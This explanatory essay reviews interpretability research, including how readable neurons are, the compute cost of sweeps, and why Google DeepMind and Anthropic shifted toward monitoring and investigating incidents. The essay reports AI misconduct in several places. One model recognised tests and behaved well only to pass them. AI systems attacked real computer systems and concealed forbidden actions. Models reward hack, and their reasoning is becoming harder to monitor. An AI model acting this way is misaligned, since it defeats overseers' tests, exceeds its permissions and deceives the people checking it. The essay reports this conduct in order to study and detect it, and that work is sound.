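All this training would be unnecessary if the model's neurons were readable. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they mostly are. In 2019, Cammarata helped find a circuit in an image model that researchers took as evidence of superposition, but now considers that interpretation a mistake (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). The best-known puzzling neuron in that model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share.

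Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since positive and negative values can serve different functions. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as a single growing concept, but a stricter judge might count more than one.

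A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

That rise looks less trivial when converted into lost training compute, as Bushnaq does. If the loss started between 2.0 and 2.2, the rise is equivalent to losing roughly half to two thirds of the training compute under the Chinchilla paper's scaling law. But the change affected the experts in every layer, and Bushnaq estimated a far larger loss of compute for a single SAE.

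Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of what each neuron they studied does. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

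Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds outside researchers, followed on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer, so its contribution is the same even though the inputs look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

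They found these meanings with the Jacobian lens, so their method still requires some one-time computation. Writing descriptions also takes compute. If an agent needed one minute of chip time per neuron, describing all 2.6 million neurons in Chinchilla would take a single chip five years. Describing the 10.5 million transcoder features in the earlier example would take 20 years, on top of the time needed to train the transcoders.

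In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind found the same weakness in SAE features.

The most detailed criticism concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number.

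| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model still needed 21.5% of its neurons, so ignoring the rest would reduce the compute for a neuron sweep by less than a factor of five. inneratom-ai also point out that Tigges and colleagues left the expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%.

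These counts measure how many neurons a model needs, not whether each one makes sense, and inneratom-ai have yet to test the 90% claim. Explaining one behaviour also doesn't require all 286,000 neurons. As inneratom-ai acknowledge, the research group Transluce had already shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful. In that work, about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's subject–verb agreement.

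Other critics doubt how far the findings reach. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether descriptions based on known text will hold for the unfamiliar prompts where models cause trouble. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* adds older evidence against neurons, reporting that the principal components of activations in the image model AlexNet gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. However, AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata attributes much of the mess in early image models to design flaws that later models lack.

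Defenders of learned features can answer that readable parts are of limited use if an explanation needs too many of them. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku described a token with an average of 235 active features, whereas Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because the transcoder leaves a fifth of the MLP activity unexplained, while using the neurons barely changes the model's loss.

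Ameisen and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2025, when they built graphs from transcoder features and from neurons, ignoring neurons below a set activation level. Transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure in the study, including how understandable the units were and how much they left out. The team still wrote that graphs built from neurons could give useful insights. Their comparison came before Goodfire's method of judging a neuron by its role in a circuit, so it doesn't show how the features would compare with neurons described that way.

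## How research groups have changed their priorities

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how a model works. Both now give priority to more immediate problems. The reasons they give for the change are mostly about things other than the compute needed for sweeps and feature dictionaries.

### Google DeepMind's simplest-method rule

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that bears on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well, such as the tendency of some models to behave better when they notice they are being tested. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress on the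 larger problem. In this case, the task could be to try to stop a model from behaving differently when it notices a test.

The team tries the simplest methods first (prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning) and designs something more complicated only if those fail. It still allows projects that begin from curiosity, but aims to limit the first exploration to about two weeks and then looks for a proxy task to test the results.

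Of these simple methods, probing and reading the reasoning are observational, while steering and changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changes are interventions. The team therefore still uses causal methods, but it now tests a few specific ideas instead of searching exhaustively.

A proxy task can also measure understanding. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, deleting that direction should make the model comply, and researchers can check this without a sweep. Anthropic ran a more demanding test, an auditing game in which one group trained a model with a hidden defect. The group then gave the model and part of its training data to four other teams, who had to explain the cause of its odd behaviour.

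The team reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a few features. It now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant for an SAE's usefulness. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which SAEs performed worse than plain probes.

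### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model. When they subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better, despite all the research that had gone into them.

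Steering is as much a causal intervention as patching is. It takes little compute because the researchers choose the direction in advance. Finding the direction from one pair of prompts takes two forward passes. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, subtracting it at one layer then takes 8,192 operations per token, or about one part in 17 million of the model's own computation. Most of the compute goes to rerunning the tests for each strength or layer the researchers try. They would need a much larger search to find which heads and neurons produce the awareness, but the audit didn't depend on knowing that.

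The result is good evidence that the original score was misleading, but 8% may not be the true rate. Steering removed only part of the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because disturbing a model's activations may cause bad behaviour that has nothing to do with tests. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. A useful control is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether the rate rises as much.

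In a companion post, Google DeepMind's researchers say they expect more realistic tests to help for a while but probably to fail in the long term, as models learn to recognize that they are being tested.

### Anthropic turns to monitoring and investigation

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team historically focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku came out of that programme. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

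One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have a greater need for monitors that read activations directly.

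*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a day earlier, provides outside support for this concern. The institute tests models before their release, and its results indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Lindsey's other main reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out why these incidents happened and explain them publicly. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation led to its decision.

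These are causal questions, but they concern one incident at a time. Similarly, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, Google DeepMind's researchers want to know whether it was scheming or merely confused, since the two call for very different responses. They look for enough evidence to settle a specific hypothesis rather than trying to prove that the model is safe in general. This also reduces the compute needed, because they can restrict their interventions to one transcript and a few competing explanations.

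### How much cost explains

Models are writing down less of their reasoning, and Anthropic has incidents to investigate. Both would be reasons for the company to change direction even if sweeps were free.

The Google DeepMind team is disappointed with how much ambitious reverse engineering has achieved, including its own. Most of its complaints are about results: SAEs still leave large errors that show no sign of going away, backup components make interventions hard to interpret, and agents' behaviour depends on long stretches of sampled text and repeated tool use. Compute is a small part of the argument. The team sees no sign that methods for building inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier models.

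Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, attributes the failure of the field's most ambitious vision to technical and practical barriers. The practical barriers might include compute, but Nanda's explanation in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* is that models are full of "complexities and messiness". Nanda doubts that anyone will understand enough of these to give robust guarantees about a model.

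More compute would help with some of the problems. Backup components, for example, are hard to find partly because there are too many combinations to test. Reasoning models also require many tests. To measure how much one sentence in a chain of reasoning matters, researchers can let the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. A chain of 100 sentences has 101 starting points, so testing every sentence takes 10,100 continuations. Even then, the standard error of each comparison can reach 7 percentage points. Reliably detecting an effect of 5 points could take 800 or more continuations from each starting point.

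More chips would solve only part of the problem. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that a resampled chain of thought often follows a completely different path, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one step. If they edit the reasoning by hand instead, they may give the model text it would never have written.

The timing also suggests that compute was not the main cause. By 2023, researchers already had gradient estimates, which make it practical to rank every neuron. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have far more compute than most university groups, so a shortage should have affected them less. This argument isn't conclusive, because an interpretability team inside a company has to compete with model training for chips.

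Compute matters more once a team has decided what to work on. The companion post recommends probes as a first layer of monitoring because this leaves more compute for interventions on the few conversations that the probes flag.

### The case for reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's team wants more researchers to choose the pragmatic approach, but it doesn't want everyone to abandon reverse engineering, which it calls one bet among several. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were already working on the pragmatic approach.

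Cammarata thinks the field gave up on studying networks directly because it misread the early evidence for superposition. If neurons are readable as they are, researchers can go straight to testing explanations of what they do.

Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from the early years of the field. Cammarata and colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, produced a last layer in which Cammarata considers 99 to 100% of the neurons easy to interpret. Retrained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

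The design of the model therefore probably caused much of the early difficulty. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which do far more than classify images. The 99% figure also depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as interpretable. Cammarata reports similar results in language models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the published percentages come from preliminary audits.

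Google DeepMind responds to such claims by asking what the explanations can be used for. By that standard, the results for neurons are mixed so far, because in Shone and Dunlap's tests neurons did better relative to trained methods at steering than at detection.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before working them out, and that a rule that research must prove useful within ten years could have excluded both. The team argues in the post that research with regular feedback makes faster progress, even if AGI is 20 years away, and compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

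The commenter has a point about discoveries that no existing task would reward, but the examples are selective. Many other people pursued grand theories that led nowhere, and they might have stopped sooner if they'd had a milestone to meet. The team's rule also allows some curiosity-driven work, since researchers can start a project without a proxy task as long as they find one later.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that understanding models in depth would make it easier to judge whether they are sentient and might deserve rights. It is hard to devise a short-term proxy task for that question because there is no agreed answer to score results against.

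The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic researchers use extra resources to work with a model's internals, then have to compete with black-box methods that don't need those resources. Their work survives if it performs better, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. This is a fair concern about SAEs and natural language autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train. It applies less to probes and steering vectors, which add almost no compute to running the model. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, steering was useful because the ordinary tests had stopped working.

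*Balancing Rigor and Utility* makes a more practical criticism, that the pragmatic approach doesn't specify how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. The Sonnet score aroused suspicion because it fell to zero, but a fall from 8% to 5% might have passed for genuine improvement. Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to look regularly for ways their proxy could mislead them, but this works only if someone thinks of the right failure.

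Reverse engineering still attracts commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire also works on more immediate problems. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

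### Shared models and tools

Researchers outside the large companies may have a good hypothesis but no way to test it on a large model. Shared services such as NDIF help because a small set of interventions needs a lot of memory but very little computing time.

Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a practical setup might use sixteen H100s. Running 10,000 patches a day on 100-token prompts would take 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, which the sixteen chips could complete in about two minutes if the software kept them fully busy. A group with its own chips would leave them idle for most of the day, whereas a shared service can use them for hundreds of other experiments.

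Sharing hardware helps much less with an exhaustive search, which takes the same amount of chip time whoever owns the chips. This model has about 6.7 million neurons, and patching each one separately, at one position in a single 100-token prompt, would occupy all sixteen chips for about a day.

Published measurements of these tools, such as the timings for vLLM-Lens, are mostly of speed. It is less clear whether shared access has led more researchers to study large models. The survey that found most papers using weak models dates from 2024, too early to measure such a change.

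Groups can also share tools they have already trained. Anthropic's October update on the J++ lens came with code, fitted lenses and an online demonstration that uses Qwen3.6-27B. Anyone who downloads one of these lenses saves the compute needed to fit it.

Outsiders still lack access to the leading commercial models. testingthewaters notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods work on models with secret architectures, though at least some of the methods will probably transfer.

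### Agents that run the experiments

AI agents can take over much of the work that made the Chinchilla study laborious. An agent can propose what a component does, write prompts to test the idea, run the interventions and revise its explanation. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest using such agents to investigate behaviour that a monitor has flagged. Each investigation could take a lot of compute, but investigations would be rare and would still cost less than paying a person to do them.

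The agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons provide some of the best measurements so far. Besides running the detection and prediction tests described earlier, the researchers checked whether a model could use a description to write text that activated the neuron. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of whether a description identifies what triggers a neuron, but showing how the neuron then affects the model's output requires intervening on the neuron itself.

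Agents are much less reliable at explaining a whole model's behaviour. Anthropic gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku with a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours. According to *We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, the agent found the root cause 12 to 15% of the time when it could use natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them.

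Agents save researchers' time, but every patch still needs a forward pass, and the agents also use compute. If an agent is as large as the model it is studying and processes 100,000 tokens to plan an experiment and interpret the results, it uses about as much compute as 1,000 patches on 100-token prompts. The agent can still reduce the total if it proposes a good hypothesis that replaces a sweep over millions of neurons.

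Automation also makes it easier to find an explanation that fits by chance. If an agent tests 1,000 wrong explanations, each with a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. The agent therefore has to use new prompts to retest any explanation that passes, which requires more forward passes.
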